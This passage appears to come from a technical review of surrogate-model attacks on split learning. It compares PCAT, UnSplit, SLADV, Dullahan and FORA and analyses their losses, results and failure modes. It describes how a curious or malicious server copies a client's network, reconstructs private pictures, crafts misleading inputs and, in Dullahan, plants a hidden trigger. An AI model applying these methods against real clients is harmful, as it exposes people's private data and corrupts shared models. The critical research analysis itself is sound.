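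A small student reached 100 percent accuracy when it learned first from a version of the teacher saved in the middle of the rise, and then from the final teacher. Versions from the beginning and end of the rise did not have this effect. Panigrahi and colleagues also used temperatures so low that the teacher's output was almost a plain label, so the benefit didn't depend on softened probabilities.

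An intermediate f_s could similarly reveal simple features that are harder to pick out from the final one. This would fit Gao and Zhang's advice to start training the surrogate when the original model's accuracy begins to rise. But this is only an analogy, because Panigrahi and colleagues used fresh examples at every step, while the PCAT server reuses a handful of pictures. Their teacher also labels the student's examples, whereas f_s does not label the surrogate's.

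There may be a simpler explanation, because the surrogate trains on so few pictures. When trained through a finished f_s, it can soon classify its ten digits almost perfectly, perhaps by exploiting a quirk of that server network. The loss is then close to zero, which leaves little to learn from. If f_s keeps changing, an embedding that depends on a quirk may stop working a few hundred steps later, so the surrogate has to find one that works for many versions of f_s. Gao and Zhang found that Vanilla-PCAT converged faster but to a lower accuracy, as this would predict. They did not test the explanation directly, for instance by training one surrogate through several finished server networks.

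### Results on three datasets

The main experiments split each network at what Gao and Zhang call layer 2. For LeNet-5, the client holds two convolutional blocks with one convolution each. For VGG16, a larger image classifier they used for CIFAR-10, each of the client's two blocks has two convolutions, so the client holds four. They used MobileNet, a network designed for phones, for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The server's pictures came from the client's own training set. The figures are accuracies in percent, with recombined accuracies for the two surrogates.

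| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's pictures per class | 5 | 250 | 10 |
| Complete network trained on those pictures alone | 63.38 | 74.16 | 13.62 |
| Surrogate trained through the finished f_s | 91.67 | 85.62 | 69.8 |
| Surrogate trained through the changing f_s | 96.89 | 89.48 | 73.46 |
| Original model | 99 | 93.2 | about 80 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the server network, f_s, at all. On Tiny ImageNet, attaching the surrogate to the finished f_s raises accuracy by 56 points, and training the surrogate alongside f_s as it changes adds fewer than four more. Training alongside f_s matters relatively more on the other two datasets, adding 5.2 points on MNIST and 3.9 on CIFAR-10.

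Gao and Zhang call the server's dataset tiny, which is fair for MNIST, where the server has 50 pictures and the client has 54,000. It is less so for CIFAR-10, where the server has 250 pictures per class, or 2,500 in all, more than 5 percent of the client's 45,000. The method needs them, because with ten pictures per class the CIFAR-10 surrogate reached only 49.03 percent accuracy. On MNIST, accuracy was already 90.77 percent with one picture per class and rose to 97.91 percent with 25. On Tiny ImageNet, it rose from 45.40 to 77.11 percent over the same range.

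Small differences in these results don't mean much, because Gao and Zhang give several scores for the same setup. They give four for MNIST with five pictures per class, ranging from 96.79 to 97.31, and three for CIFAR-10 with 250, from 88.90 to 89.48.

PCAT works even without the client's private data, although *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* objects that the method relies too much on having some of it. The objection is reasonable for the results in the table above. But in one MNIST test, ten pictures per class from outside the client's training set gave a surrogate with 98.01 percent accuracy. On CIFAR-10, 20 outside pictures per class gave 82.77 percent when the client held only the first VGG16 block. Gao and Zhang also tried ImageNet photographs with CIFAR-10's labels, and found that the surrogate got worse as the server's pictures became less like the client's.

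**Missing classes.** When the server had no pictures of the digit 3, a network trained on its pictures alone could not recognize a 3. The surrogate trained through the finished f_s got 78.91 percent of 3s right, and the one trained through the changing f_s got 94.95 percent, compared with 99.11 percent for the original model. The surrogates could recognize 3s because the server's layers had already learned from the client what makes something a 3. The surrogate only had to supply features such as edges and curves, which it could learn from other digits.

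The same test with deer in CIFAR-10 gave worse results. Accuracy on deer was 51.5 percent for the finished f_s and 70.2 percent for the changing one, compared with 95.2 percent for the original. Overall accuracy fell much less because deer are only a tenth of the test set. On MNIST, overall accuracy stayed above 90 percent even with four digits missing.

When MobileNet was split at four increasingly deep points, the surrogate's accuracy fell from 79.01 percent to 78.23, 75.33 and 68.63 percent. A deeper split gives the client more layers and the server fewer, and either change could make copying harder. When Gao and Zhang instead deepened the client's part of MobileNet by adding blocks, the surrogate's accuracy hardly changed, going from 74.52 to 74.75 percent. Widening the client's layers lowered it to 73.70 percent. The loss of server layers may therefore account for much of the decline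 at deeper splits. Zhu and colleagues similarly attribute PCAT's failure to infer labels at deep splits to the smaller server network, which contains less information about the client's data.

A surrogate with the client's own architecture scored highest on both datasets, narrowly ahead of a larger one. On MNIST, it scored 97.17 percent, compared with 97.13 for a larger surrogate and 73.60 for one with a single convolution instead of two. On CIFAR-10, the scores were 88.90 for the same architecture, 88.35 for a larger one, 87.54 for a smaller one and 84.96 for one built from residual blocks, which add a layer's input to its output. A server that doesn't know the client's architecture would therefore do better to choose a surrogate that is too large than one that is too small.

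In the U-shaped arrangement, the server also has to train a surrogate of the last network f_l, and it cannot match labels because it doesn't receive them. Gao and Zhang report 96.98 percent on MNIST with 25 pictures per class and 93.28 percent on CIFAR-10 with 250. The CIFAR-10 figure is puzzling because it is about four points higher than in the two-part arrangement, where the server knows more, and slightly higher than the original model's 93.2 percent in the two-part tests. Someone would need to repeat the experiment before concluding that keeping the last network private makes the client easier to copy.

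### The comparison with UnSplit

Gao and Zhang compare their surrogates with those of UnSplit, which estimates the client's pictures and weights together. The table gives each surrogate's accuracy in percent and, in parentheses, how many points it fell below its own original model. PCAT used five private pictures per class on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10.

| Split in Gao and Zhang's count | UnSplit | PCAT |
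|---|---|---|
| MNIST, layer 1 | 93.75 (4.25) | 98.75 (0.25) |
| MNIST, layer 2 | 63.3 (34.7) | 96.79 (2.21) |
| CIFAR-10, layer 1 | 43.69 (27.31) | 91.10 (2.10) |
| CIFAR-10, layer 2 | 22.12 (48.88) | 78.57 (14.63) |

The four UnSplit figures are identical, to every decimal place given, to results in the 2021 preprint of *UnSplit* at depths 3 and 6 for MNIST and depths 4 and 8 for CIFAR-10. Gao and Zhang almost certainly copied them instead of running UnSplit on their own networks. Yet their introduction presents the 22.1 percent as UnSplit's result on VGG16. In the preprint, that result is for a much smaller network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers. The original smaller network scored 71 percent, while Gao and Zhang's original VGG16 scored 93.2, so about 22 points of the difference between the two CIFAR-10 columns come from the networks being copied.

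Whether the splits match depends on how the UnSplit preprint counts depth. It probably counts activation and pooling steps as well as layers with weights, because it describes its eight splits as the first eight possible ones and says that it leaves out later ones. If it counted only layers with weights, the depth-8 client would have the whole CIFAR-10 network and the comparison would make no sense. If it counts every step, depth 3 on MNIST would be a convolution, an activation and a pooling step, the same as Gao and Zhang's first block. On CIFAR-10, depths 4 and 8 would contain two and four convolutions, the same numbers as VGG16 has by the end of its first and second blocks. Gao and Zhang's matching of the splits would then be sensible, although the networks still differ.

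The different assumptions about data are a bigger problem. UnSplit needs no pictures but requires the server to know the client's architecture, while PCAT requires labeled pictures but not knowledge of the architecture. The 50 MNIST pictures that PCAT used are enough to train a complete network to 63.38 percent accuracy without any attack, which is as good as UnSplit's copy at the deeper split. A server with labeled pictures would therefore have little reason to use UnSplit at that split.

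PCAT's own CIFAR-10 results also vary more than the table shows. When the client holds one block, Gao and Zhang report the table's 91.10 percent in one experiment but 86.50 percent in the undefended baseline of another, even though the server had twice as many private images in the second.

None of this changes the ranking. The parentheses show each surrogate's drop in accuracy from its own baseline, which removes the advantage of the better original model, and PCAT still loses far less in every row. Zhu and colleagues later ran both methods on the same networks, but compared the pictures recovered with each surrogate, not the surrogates' accuracy. PCAT recovered rough pictures at the shallower splits, while UnSplit failed at every split. At the shallowest split, an iteration of split training took about 0.11 seconds with PCAT and about 70 minutes with UnSplit.

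Zhu and colleagues also criticize PCAT, pointing out that Gao and Zhang tested it on unusually wide networks with at most four convolutional layers on the client's side for CIFAR-10. A wide network sends a large embedding, which reveals more about the picture. With VGG16's usual dimensions, the embedding after the second block has 8,192 numbers, while a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072. On a narrower network with up to 15 client layers, the error in PCAT's recovered pictures more than doubled between the shallowest and deepest splits.

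### Right answers from different embeddings

Zhu and colleagues regard PCAT as essentially a slightly improved version of the simple surrogate they tried themselves. They think that surrogate failed to reproduce the client's embeddings because it overfit the server's pictures. Overfitting may be part of the reason, but in their main setup the server had as many pictures as the client, so a shortage of data can't be the only reason.

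The loss alone leaves much of the embedding undetermined. In LeNet-5 with its usual dimensions, for example, the first server layer multiplies the 400 numbers in the embedding by a 120 × 400 matrix W. For any vector v with Wv = 0, the embeddings z and z + v give exactly the same predictions. These vectors form a space of at least 400 − 120 = 280 dimensions.

Training does nothing directly to correct the surrogate in those dimensions. If δ is the gradient at the layer's 120 outputs, the gradient that reaches the embedding is Wᵀδ, and its component along v is

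v · Wᵀδ = (Wv) · δ = 0.

The surrogate's output can still change along v, but only as a side effect of changes made for other reasons. W changes during training, so a difference that has no effect on the final f_s may have affected an earlier version of it. This could be another reason the full method works better. Gao and Zhang found that it brought the surrogate's embeddings closer to the client's than Vanilla-PCAT did. Later layers give the surrogate more room to differ from the client, because f_s reduces each embedding to ten scores and accuracy depends only on which score is highest.

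Research on model stitching suggests that networks do use this freedom. Stitching connects the first part of one trained network to the last part of another through a small trainable layer, and researchers have used the combined network's accuracy to judge how similar the two networks' representations are. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues found in *Model Stitching* (2023) that stitching could give high accuracy even when it fed a late layer's output into a much earlier part of another network. They suspected that the connecting layer was producing different representations that happened to work, instead of the ones the receiving layers had been trained on.

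In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) tested this suspicion on CIFAR-10 classifiers. They trained the connecting layer in two ways, with everything else frozen. Task loss matching trains the layer for correct classification, as PCAT does. Direct matching minimizes the distance between the layer's output and the representation the receiving network would have produced from the same picture. They then trained detectors to tell genuine representations from unfamiliar ones. After task loss matching, the detectors could usually separate the stitched representations from genuine ones almost perfectly, even though classification accuracy was mostly excellent. When direct matching gave high accuracy, the representations looked genuine.

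In some cases, Balogh and Jelasity connected a layer to the next layer of the same network, so the connecting layer only had to pass its input through unchanged. Although they initialized it to do this, task loss matching still sometimes led it to produce unfamiliar representations. The connecting layer computed only a weighted sum plus a constant at each position. A PCAT surrogate is a whole front end with nonlinear layers and a random start, so it has more freedom to learn such representations.

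One exception favors PCAT. When Balogh and Jelasity connected an early layer to itself, or to its counterpart in a different network, the representations stayed close to genuine ones. A client usually holds the early layers, so a surrogate of a shallow client may be a better copy than the general result suggests. A poor copy should be more likely at deeper splits, where PCAT's accuracy also falls.

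Direct matching would avoid much of this problem, but it needs the client's embeddings of the server's own pictures, which a split-learning server has no way to get. The server does have thousands of embeddings from the client, but PCAT doesn't use them to train its surrogate.

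## 2023 to 2024: matching the distribution of the embeddings

The server can learn from the client's embeddings only with unpaired data. It receives f_c(x) for the client's unknown pictures x and can compute g(x′) by running its own pictures x′ through the surrogate, g, but it never has both networks' embeddings of the same picture. A difference between f_c(x) and g(x′) may therefore come from the networks, the pictures or both.

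Three attacks from 2023 and 2024 train a surrogate on unpaired data of this kind without needing labels. All three can work when the client's architecture is unknown.

### Comparing embeddings of different pictures

The crudest option is to compare the embeddings anyway, as Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) do in *On the Robustness of Split Learning against Adversarial Attacks*. In their attack, SLADV, the server uses a stand-in for the client network to prepare inputs that the finished model will misclassify.

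At each training step, the client sends its embeddings as usual. The server runs some of its own pictures through the surrogate and calculates the distance

L = ‖g(x′) − f_c(x)‖₂,

which is the square root of the summed squared differences. It updates the surrogate to reduce this distance. It also works out how the distance changes with the client's embedding, multiplies that gradient by a weight α, and adds it to the ordinary gradient it returns to the client. The surrogate therefore moves toward the client network while the client network moves toward the surrogate. This makes the server malicious, if only mildly. Fan and colleagues argue that clients can't recognize the tampering from the returned gradients alone, but they report no test against a detection method.

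The trouble with this loss is that a good copy does badly on it. Take the squared distance, which is easier to analyze, and let μ be the average of the client's embeddings. If the server picks its pictures independently of the client's, then

E‖g(x′) − f_c(x)‖² = E‖g(x′) − μ‖² + E‖f_c(x) − μ‖².

The cross term, 2E[(g(x′) − μ) · (μ − f_c(x))], is zero because its two factors are independent and the second has mean zero. The surrogate does not affect the last term of the equation, so it can only reduce the term before it, which is zero when g(x′) = μ for every picture. The best surrogate by this measure therefore ignores its input and always returns the client's average embedding.

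Suppose the embedding is a single number and the client produces 0, 1 and 2 equally often. A surrogate that always returns 1 has an average squared distance of 2/3 from the client's output, while a perfect copy of the client, run on independent pictures, has an average squared distance of 4/3.

Fan and colleagues use the unsquared distance, which leads to the same conclusion. The best constant is now the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance from the client's embeddings. In the example this is again 1, and its average distance of 0.67 is lower than the perfect copy's 0.89.

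Updating the client doesn't fix the loss, because the extra gradient also pulls the client's embeddings toward a single point. The ordinary task prevents a collapse, since a client that sent the same embedding for every picture would give the server no way to classify them. The client can also get closer to the surrogate just by shrinking its embeddings, and later layers that normalize their inputs could undo much of the shrinkage. The distance would then fall without the two networks treating pictures any more alike.

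### How much comes from moving the client

Fan and colleagues tested SLADV on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 17 convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Ten clients trained it on 40,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, keeping the first two layers and the last one private. The surrogate had two convolutional layers with residual connections. The table gives results for a server with 4,096 other CIFAR-10 pictures. The drop is how far the misleading inputs lowered the model's accuracy, in percentage points.

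| Weight α of the added gradient | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Drop caused by misleading inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.25 | 12.58 |
| 0.01 | 80.58 | 16.77 |
| 0.1 | 80.25 | 21.33 |
| 1 | 78.12 | 29.86 |
| 10 | 76.34 | 30.52 |
| 100 | 75.67 | 31.08 |

In the published procedure, α affects only the gradient sent to the client. At α = 0, the server still trains the surrogate on the client's embeddings but does not alter the client. The drop is then 12.58 points, against 29.86 at the default α of 1, so more than half of the attack's effect depends on changing the client. Fan and colleagues take the table as evidence that greater similarity between the networks makes the attack stronger. That may be true, but the similarity seems to come largely from changes to the client.

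Even the 12.58 points may not reflect much copying, because an untrained surrogate or random noise of the same size might also lower accuracy. The paper doesn't report how much either would lower it.

Interfering also lowers the model's ordinary accuracy, by about three points at α = 1 and by more than five at α = 100. A loss of one point would be hard to distinguish from noise. At α = 0 the server's pictures can't affect the client, yet the reported accuracy still varies from 80.36 to 81.47 percent depending on which pictures the server had.

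The attack needs little data, and the pictures don't have to resemble the client's. With 256 CIFAR-10 pictures the drop was 29.43 points, about the same as with 8,192. With 4,096 photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like the client's animals and vehicles, it was 27.84 points. CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes, gave a drop of 35.22 points, more than CIFAR-10 itself. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the simple features that early layers extract from almost any photograph. That explains why other pictures work about as well as CIFAR-10, but not why CIFAR-100 works better.

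The depth of the client's part matters more. As it grew from its shallowest setting to its deepest, the drop fell from 29.86 to 15.89 points with a fixed surrogate, and to 18.56 points when the surrogate grew too. A larger surrogate therefore made up for only a small part of the decrease.

### A bound that weakens when it is needed

Fan and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that a close copy is useful for their purpose. The attack depends on gradients, meaning how the output changes when the picture changes slightly, so the surrogate's gradients should resemble the client's. Let d be the largest distance between f_c(x) and g(x) for any picture x, and let δ be a small change to the picture. Approximating each gradient by the change in output divided by the change in input gives

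‖∇f_c(x) − ∇g(x)‖ ≤ 2d / ‖δ‖, approximately.

The factor of 2 is there because the outputs can differ by up to d both before and after the change. The approximation is good only when δ is small, but halving δ doubles the difference that the bound permits, and this difference grows without limit as δ shrinks.

For example, let f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x). Their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes differ by up to 10. With δ = 0.001, the formula gives a bound of 20 on the slope difference, which is correct but too loose to be useful. With δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.2, which is wrong because g oscillates many times within that distance. Close outputs guarantee close gradients only if another constraint keeps the functions smooth.

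A more basic problem is that d compares the two networks on the same picture, whereas the training loss compares them on different ones. A surrogate that minimized the loss would be constant, so its gradient would be zero everywhere and it couldn't help in preparing misleading inputs. If the trained surrogates are useful, it must be because training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, or because the client has become more like them.

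### Training against a discriminator

In *Dullahan*, a 2024 attack on the U-shaped arrangement by Yuwen Pu, Zhuoyuan Ding and colleagues, the server completes split training honestly. During the last pass through the training data, it records every embedding the client sends. The client is still updating its layers, so the embeddings come from many versions of f_c, but the differences between them should be small by then. After training, the server builds the surrogate and uses it to plant a hidden trigger in its own layers.

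The server also has auxiliary pictures. For CIFAR-10 it has 5,000 and the client has 45,000, and for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it has 6,000 each and the client has 54,000 each. The auxiliary pictures come from the same training sets as the client's but don't overlap with them, and they include equal numbers from each class. This assumption is generous, because a real server would rarely have pictures that match the client's so well.

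The discriminator D takes an embedding and returns a number between 0 and 1, which should be high for the client's embeddings and low for the surrogate's. Each training step has two parts:

1. The server takes a batch of recorded embeddings and a batch of its own pictures, and runs the pictures through the surrogate. It updates the discriminator to reduce log(1 − D(f_c(x))) + log D(g(x′)).
2. The server holds the discriminator fixed and updates the surrogate to reduce log(1 − D(g(x′))), which makes the discriminator more likely to mistake its embeddings for the client's.

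Pu and colleagues repeat this for about 200 passes through the data. Their method reverses the roles in Pasquini and colleagues' hijacking attack, since the surrogate has to imitate the client and the server never sends a false gradient.

Minimizing the discriminator's loss as printed correctly pushes D toward 1 on the client's embeddings and toward 0 on the surrogate's, but the loss has no minimum. It falls toward minus infinity as D approaches the correct value on any embedding, so the discriminator can keep lowering it by becoming more confident about embeddings it already classifies correctly. The usual loss, −log D(f_c(x)) − log(1 − D(g(x′))), penalizes mistakes instead and can't go below zero.

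With the usual loss, it is possible to calculate what an ideal discriminator would do. If embeddings near some value z have density p(z) under the client and q(z) under the surrogate, the best output is

D(z) = p(z) / (p(z) + q(z)).

Where the client's embeddings are three times as common as the surrogate's, D is 0.75. Training the surrogate to produce more embeddings of that kind can make its output harder to distinguish from the client's. When the two densities are equal everywhere, D is 0.5 everywhere and the surrogate needs no further correction.

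Against this ideal discriminator, training the surrogate amounts to minimizing a quantity built from two KL divergences:

JS(p, q) = ½ D_KL(p‖m) + ½ D_KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2.

This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, unlike KL, is symmetric and always finite. Here it compares two whole populations of embeddings, whereas Pu and colleagues later evaluate their surrogate by using KL to compare two networks on the same picture.

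A constant surrogate does very badly by this standard, because the discriminator only has to learn one value to recognize every fake. The loss therefore avoids the main defect of SLADV's loss. But a real discriminator is far from ideal. In one of the main experiments, the client holds the first ten layers of a ResNet-50 and sends 16,384 numbers per CIFAR-10 picture, and 45,000 examples are too few to estimate a distribution over that many numbers in full detail. In practice, the surrogate counts as matching the client once the discriminator can no longer tell their embeddings apart.

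When the server didn't know the client's architecture, Pu and colleagues used a generic surrogate with two or three convolutions followed by six residual blocks. Compared with when the server knew the architecture, the planted trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 75.4 percent to around 70 percent for ResNet-50, hardly changed for the related ResNeXt-50, and rose slightly for VGG16. This is only weak evidence that architecture doesn't matter for copying, because the trigger worked even though the recombined model was much less accurate than the original.

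### Adding a fixed measure of difference

Xiaoyang Xu, Mengda Yang and colleagues presented *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2024. Their attack, FORA (feature-oriented reconstruction attack), combines a discriminator with a second loss. The server trains the surrogate throughout split learning, on each batch of embeddings as it arrives. It then trains a decoder to turn the surrogate's embeddings back into pictures, and applies that decoder to the client's final embeddings.

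The second loss is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It relies on a kernel, a function k(a, b) that gives the similarity of two embeddings. A common choice is exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is

MMD² = E k(z, z₂) + E k(w, w₂) − 2 E k(z, w),

where z and z₂ are independent embeddings from the client, and w and w₂ are independent embeddings from the surrogate. If the two sets have the same distribution, an embedding is on average as similar to members of the other set as to members of its own, and the terms cancel.

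In the earlier example, the client produced 0, 1 and 2 equally often. With σ = 1, the average similarity within the client's set is 0.633. A surrogate that always returns 1 has an average similarity of 1 within its own set and 0.738 with the client's, so its squared MMD is 0.633 + 1 − 1.475, or about 0.158. A perfect copy has an MMD of zero. SLADV's loss ranks these two surrogates in the opposite order because it averages the distances between individual embeddings, while MMD summarizes each set before comparing them.

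The width σ determines which differences the kernel detects. A very wide kernel mostly detects differences between the averages, and a very narrow one scores nearly all pairs as dissimilar. Xu and colleagues use a weighted sum of several kernels, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, so they don't have to choose a single kernel.

Unlike a discriminator, MMD needs no training, so it can't fall behind the surrogate or get too far ahead of it as the surrogate trains. But a discriminator can learn to detect differences that a fixed kernel would miss. Combining the two is therefore sensible, but the paper doesn't test either loss alone, so it's unclear how much MMD adds.

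### FORA's results and the data behind them

The main experiments used a MobileNet classifier for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 that recognizes smiles in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The server had 5,000 pictures from CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes, and 10,000 faces from FFHQ. It built its surrogate from plain convolutional blocks, without knowing the client's layers. For comparison, Xu and colleagues gave PCAT 5 percent of the client's own CIFAR-10 training pictures and 10 percent of its CelebA pictures. The table gives the structural similarity between the recovered pictures and the originals.

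| Split point | CIFAR-10, PCAT | CIFAR-10, FORA | CelebA, PCAT | CelebA, FORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shallowest) | 0.853 | 0.926 | 0.333 | 0.485 |
| 2 | 0.642 | 0.830 | 0.316 | 0.476 |
| 3 | 0.291 | 0.622 | 0.164 | 0.191 |
| 4 (deepest) | 0.121 | 0.030 | 0.092 | 0.192 |

FORA did better than PCAT at every split except the deepest one on CIFAR-10, even though PCAT had some of the client's private pictures. The largest gain came at the third CIFAR-10 split, where PCAT's reconstructions score just below 0.3, the threshold He and colleagues used for recognizable pictures, and FORA's score well above it. A direct comparison of embeddings at the second split also favored FORA's surrogate. So the client's embeddings contain information that PCAT did not use. By the fourth split, neither method recovered much.

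Xu and colleagues then varied the number of pictures the server had at the second split. Halving it made almost no visible difference. With 1,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for CelebA, about 2 and 1.2 percent of the client's training sets, the results lost some detail but kept their outlines, as the examples in the published version show.

Missing classes lowered scores moderately. On CIFAR-10, a server with only vehicle images scored 0.768 and one with only animal images scored 0.732, compared with 0.830 for a server with both. Xu and colleagues suggest that vehicle images vary more and so give the surrogate broader training.

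A mismatch in the type of photograph can matter much more. Replacing the FFHQ faces with faces from CelebA's test set raised the score from 0.476 to 0.777, while replacing CINIC-10 with pictures from CIFAR-10's test set raised it only from 0.830 to 0.832. Xu and colleagues think face collections are sensitive to how their makers selected and aligned the photographs.

Matching distributions makes sense only if the client's pictures and the server's are alike, because otherwise even a perfect copy of f_c would produce a different distribution of embeddings. If the server's pictures are generally brighter, for instance, the surrogate can reduce its loss by learning to darken every picture before imitating f_c. If the server's faces are larger in the frame, it can do the same by treating them as smaller. The surrogate compensates more for these differences as it gets better at matching the distributions,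 though it should not compensate for them at all.

The CelebA result can't measure this effect precisely, because the server trains its decoder on the same auxiliary pictures. Better pictures improve the decoder as well as the surrogate, and the score reflects both. The same objection applies to the tests of set size and missing classes.

Xu and colleagues tried plain convolutional blocks, residual blocks and the densely connected blocks of DenseNet for the surrogate, and all three scored similarly on both datasets. This agrees with Pu and colleagues' results and suggests that the earlier requirement to know the client's architecture was unnecessary, at least for shallow splits.

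### The right distribution from the wrong network

Even with unlimited data and a perfect discriminator, a surrogate can match the client's distribution without being a copy of the client. Let x have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the client network be f(x) = x. Now consider the surrogate g(x) = −x. The normal distribution is symmetric, so both networks' outputs have exactly the same distribution. An ideal discriminator returns 0.5 for every output and the MMD is zero. But on the same input, the mean squared difference is

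E(f(x) − g(x))² = E(2x)² = 4.

A surrogate that always returned 0 would have a mean squared difference of 1, and one that returned an unrelated random number from the same distribution would have a difference of 2. The sign-flipped surrogate is worse than both when outputs are compared input by input, but no test that compares only the two collections of outputs can detect this.

Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) describe the general form of this ambiguity in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*. They study how to convert one type of data into another, such as photographs from one style to another, using unpaired examples. If a function m rearranges the inputs without changing their distribution, then f(m(x)) has the same distribution as f(x), so matching distributions can't distinguish f from the combination of f and m. For a normal distribution with mean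 μ, one such function is m(x) = 2μ − x. They cite earlier work showing that such functions exist for all continuous distributions under mild conditions.

In one illustration, several conversion programs had to learn to rotate handwritten digits, using a set of upright digits and a set of rotated ones. The programs produced convincing rotated digits, and the collection as a whole looked right, but they turned a 7 into a different number.

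Color can go wrong in the same way. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (2020) notes that several results with different tints may be equally plausible for the same picture in CycleGAN, a well-known program that learns from unpaired examples to convert pictures. CycleGAN also learns the reverse conversion and checks that a round trip returns the original, but a program that swaps red and blue on the way out can pass this check by swapping them again on the way back. *AlignFlow* (2019) similarly finds that making the conversion reversible reduces the ambiguity without removing it.

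### What narrows the choice in practice

A surrogate can exploit a rearrangement only if its layers can carry it out. A shallow convolutional surrogate can't swap one digit for another or scramble the pixels before imitating f_c, but it can easily invert light and dark, as the analysis of UnSplit showed. A surrogate with large enough filters could also shift each picture by a pixel, which would change every embedding but hardly affect the statistics of the collection.

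The pictures can rule out some of these. MNIST digits are white on black, so a surrogate that embeds each one as if it were its negative produces embeddings very unlike the client's. Such a surrogate is harder to rule out with photographs, because within a small patch, an edge from dark to light is about as common as one from light to dark. Negatives can therefore pass for ordinary pictures if the discriminator relies mainly on small details. Larger areas contain more clues, such as bright skies above darker ground, but whether training makes use of them may depend on where it starts.

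*LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026), which reran FORA on CIFAR-10 while testing a defense, contains some evidence of inversion. With no defense, a decoder trained on the surrogate scored a structural similarity of −0.42. A decoder trained on the client's true picture–embedding pairs scored 0.940, so the embeddings contained plenty of information and the surrogate caused the low score. When the client compressed its embeddings by factors of 8, 16 and 32 with a small trained layer, the surrogate's scores were 0.61, −0.37 and 0.58.

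Cihangiroglu and colleagues attribute the negative scores to a shift in average color from about 115 to about 130. On a scale of 0 to 255, that shift would account for only about 2 percent of the squared error they report. It could turn the brightness part of the similarity score negative only if they calculated the score on a scale that includes negative numbers.

Inversion fits the numbers better. Structural similarity is normally negative when the light parts of one picture correspond to the dark parts of the other. The reported pixel error is equivalent to a mean squared error of about 0.19 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For typical CIFAR-10 pictures, a uniform gray rectangle would have an error of roughly 0.06 and an exact negative roughly 0.25, about four times as much, as in the sign-flip example. The similarity scores also jump between about 0.6 and −0.4 with no clear relation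 to the amount of compression, as they might if each run settled on one of two solutions by chance. Cihangiroglu and colleagues describe the undefended pictures as identifiable, which a negative would be. This is still an inference from four runs, and Xu and colleagues' results show no sign of the problem. Training several surrogates from different random starts and inspecting the pictures would show whether some are inverted.

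Shrestha and colleagues prove that a single known input–output pair can remove the ambiguity when the function is simple enough. Their main condition is that each input affects only some of the outputs, and that for each input there is a group of outputs that have only that input in common. They then look for a function that matches the distributions, agrees with the known pair, and has as few input–output dependencies as possible. Under these conditions, and some technical ones, only the correct function remains. In the sign-flip example, knowing that an input of 1 gives an output of 1 rules out g(x) = −x. An input of exactly 0 would not, but the chance of drawing it is zero.

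The theorem doesn't apply directly to split learning. It requires a reversible function, and a client network with pooling and ReLU activations discards information. The server also has no known pair. But early convolutional layers are local roughly as the condition requires, since each output depends on a small patch of the picture, while deeper outputs depend on most of it. This may be one reason distribution matching works better at shallow splits. It also suggests that a client should be careful about revealing even one training picture, because the server might match it to an embedding and rule out many false copies.

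Labels can also help. Shrestha and colleagues describe an earlier approach that matches distributions separately within each class, which allows fewer rearrangements. If the client in the sign-flip example labeled its inputs as positive or negative, the flipped surrogate would fail because it would produce negative outputs for the positive class. Labels that recorded only whether an input was large or small would not reveal the flip. In the two-part arrangement, the server could match class by class if it also had labels for its own pictures. FORA uses neither the client's labels nor the server network, so it works equally well in the U-shaped arrangement.

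## 2024: KL divergence as the test of a surrogate

In *Dullahan*, Pu and colleagues trained a surrogate on unpaired embeddings, then ran the same pictures through the surrogate and the real client network and measured the KL divergence between the two outputs. This comparison could in principle detect a surrogate that fools a discriminator by matching the client's whole collection of embeddings but still gets individual pictures wrong.

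Pu and colleagues did this for ResNet-50, with a server that knew the client's architecture. They plot the surrogate's divergence before training and after nearly 200 passes through the data, and conclude that training made the surrogate more similar to the client. When they attached each version to the remaining layers, accuracy was 10.12 percent with the untrained surrogate and 55.48 percent with the trained one, compared with 81.30 percent for the original model.

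This test, like any direct measure of fidelity, requires the real f_c, so a server could not use it to decide when to stop training or which of several surrogates to keep.

The values appear only in the plot. Neither version of the paper explains which network's output comes first in the divergence, or how an embedding of 16,384 numbers became a probability distribution. There are several ways to make this conversion, and they can give opposite answers.

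### Turning one embedding into probabilities

Each network produces just one embedding for a picture. The KL divergence between the raw outputs is zero if the two embeddings are identical and infinite if they differ at all, because each network then puts all its probability on a point that the other never produces. To get a value in between, the researcher first has to turn the numbers in each embedding into probabilities.

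Softmax is the most likely choice. It treats the embedding's coordinates as class scores. If no coordinate is negative, as after a ReLU, dividing each one by the sum of all coordinates also works. The table applies both conversions to embeddings of three numbers. The KL values are in nats, with (2, 1, 0) as the first argument. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

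| | (2, 1, 0) and (5, 4, 3) | (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| KL after softmax | 0 | 0.160 |
| KL after dividing by the total | 0.313 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 9 | 1.67 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.885 | 1 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between coordinates. Adding 3 to every coordinate of (2, 1, 0) leaves its probabilities at (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), so the first pair has a KL of zero. Doubling every coordinate doubles the differences, which gives the second pair a KL of 0.160. Dividing by the total cancels the doubling but not the addition, so under that conversion the second pair is the perfect match instead of the first.

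The server network receives the raw numbers, so a difference that softmax removes can still change the prediction. If f_s chose one class whenever the first coordinate was above 3.5 and another otherwise, it would classify (2, 1, 0) and (5, 4, 3) differently.

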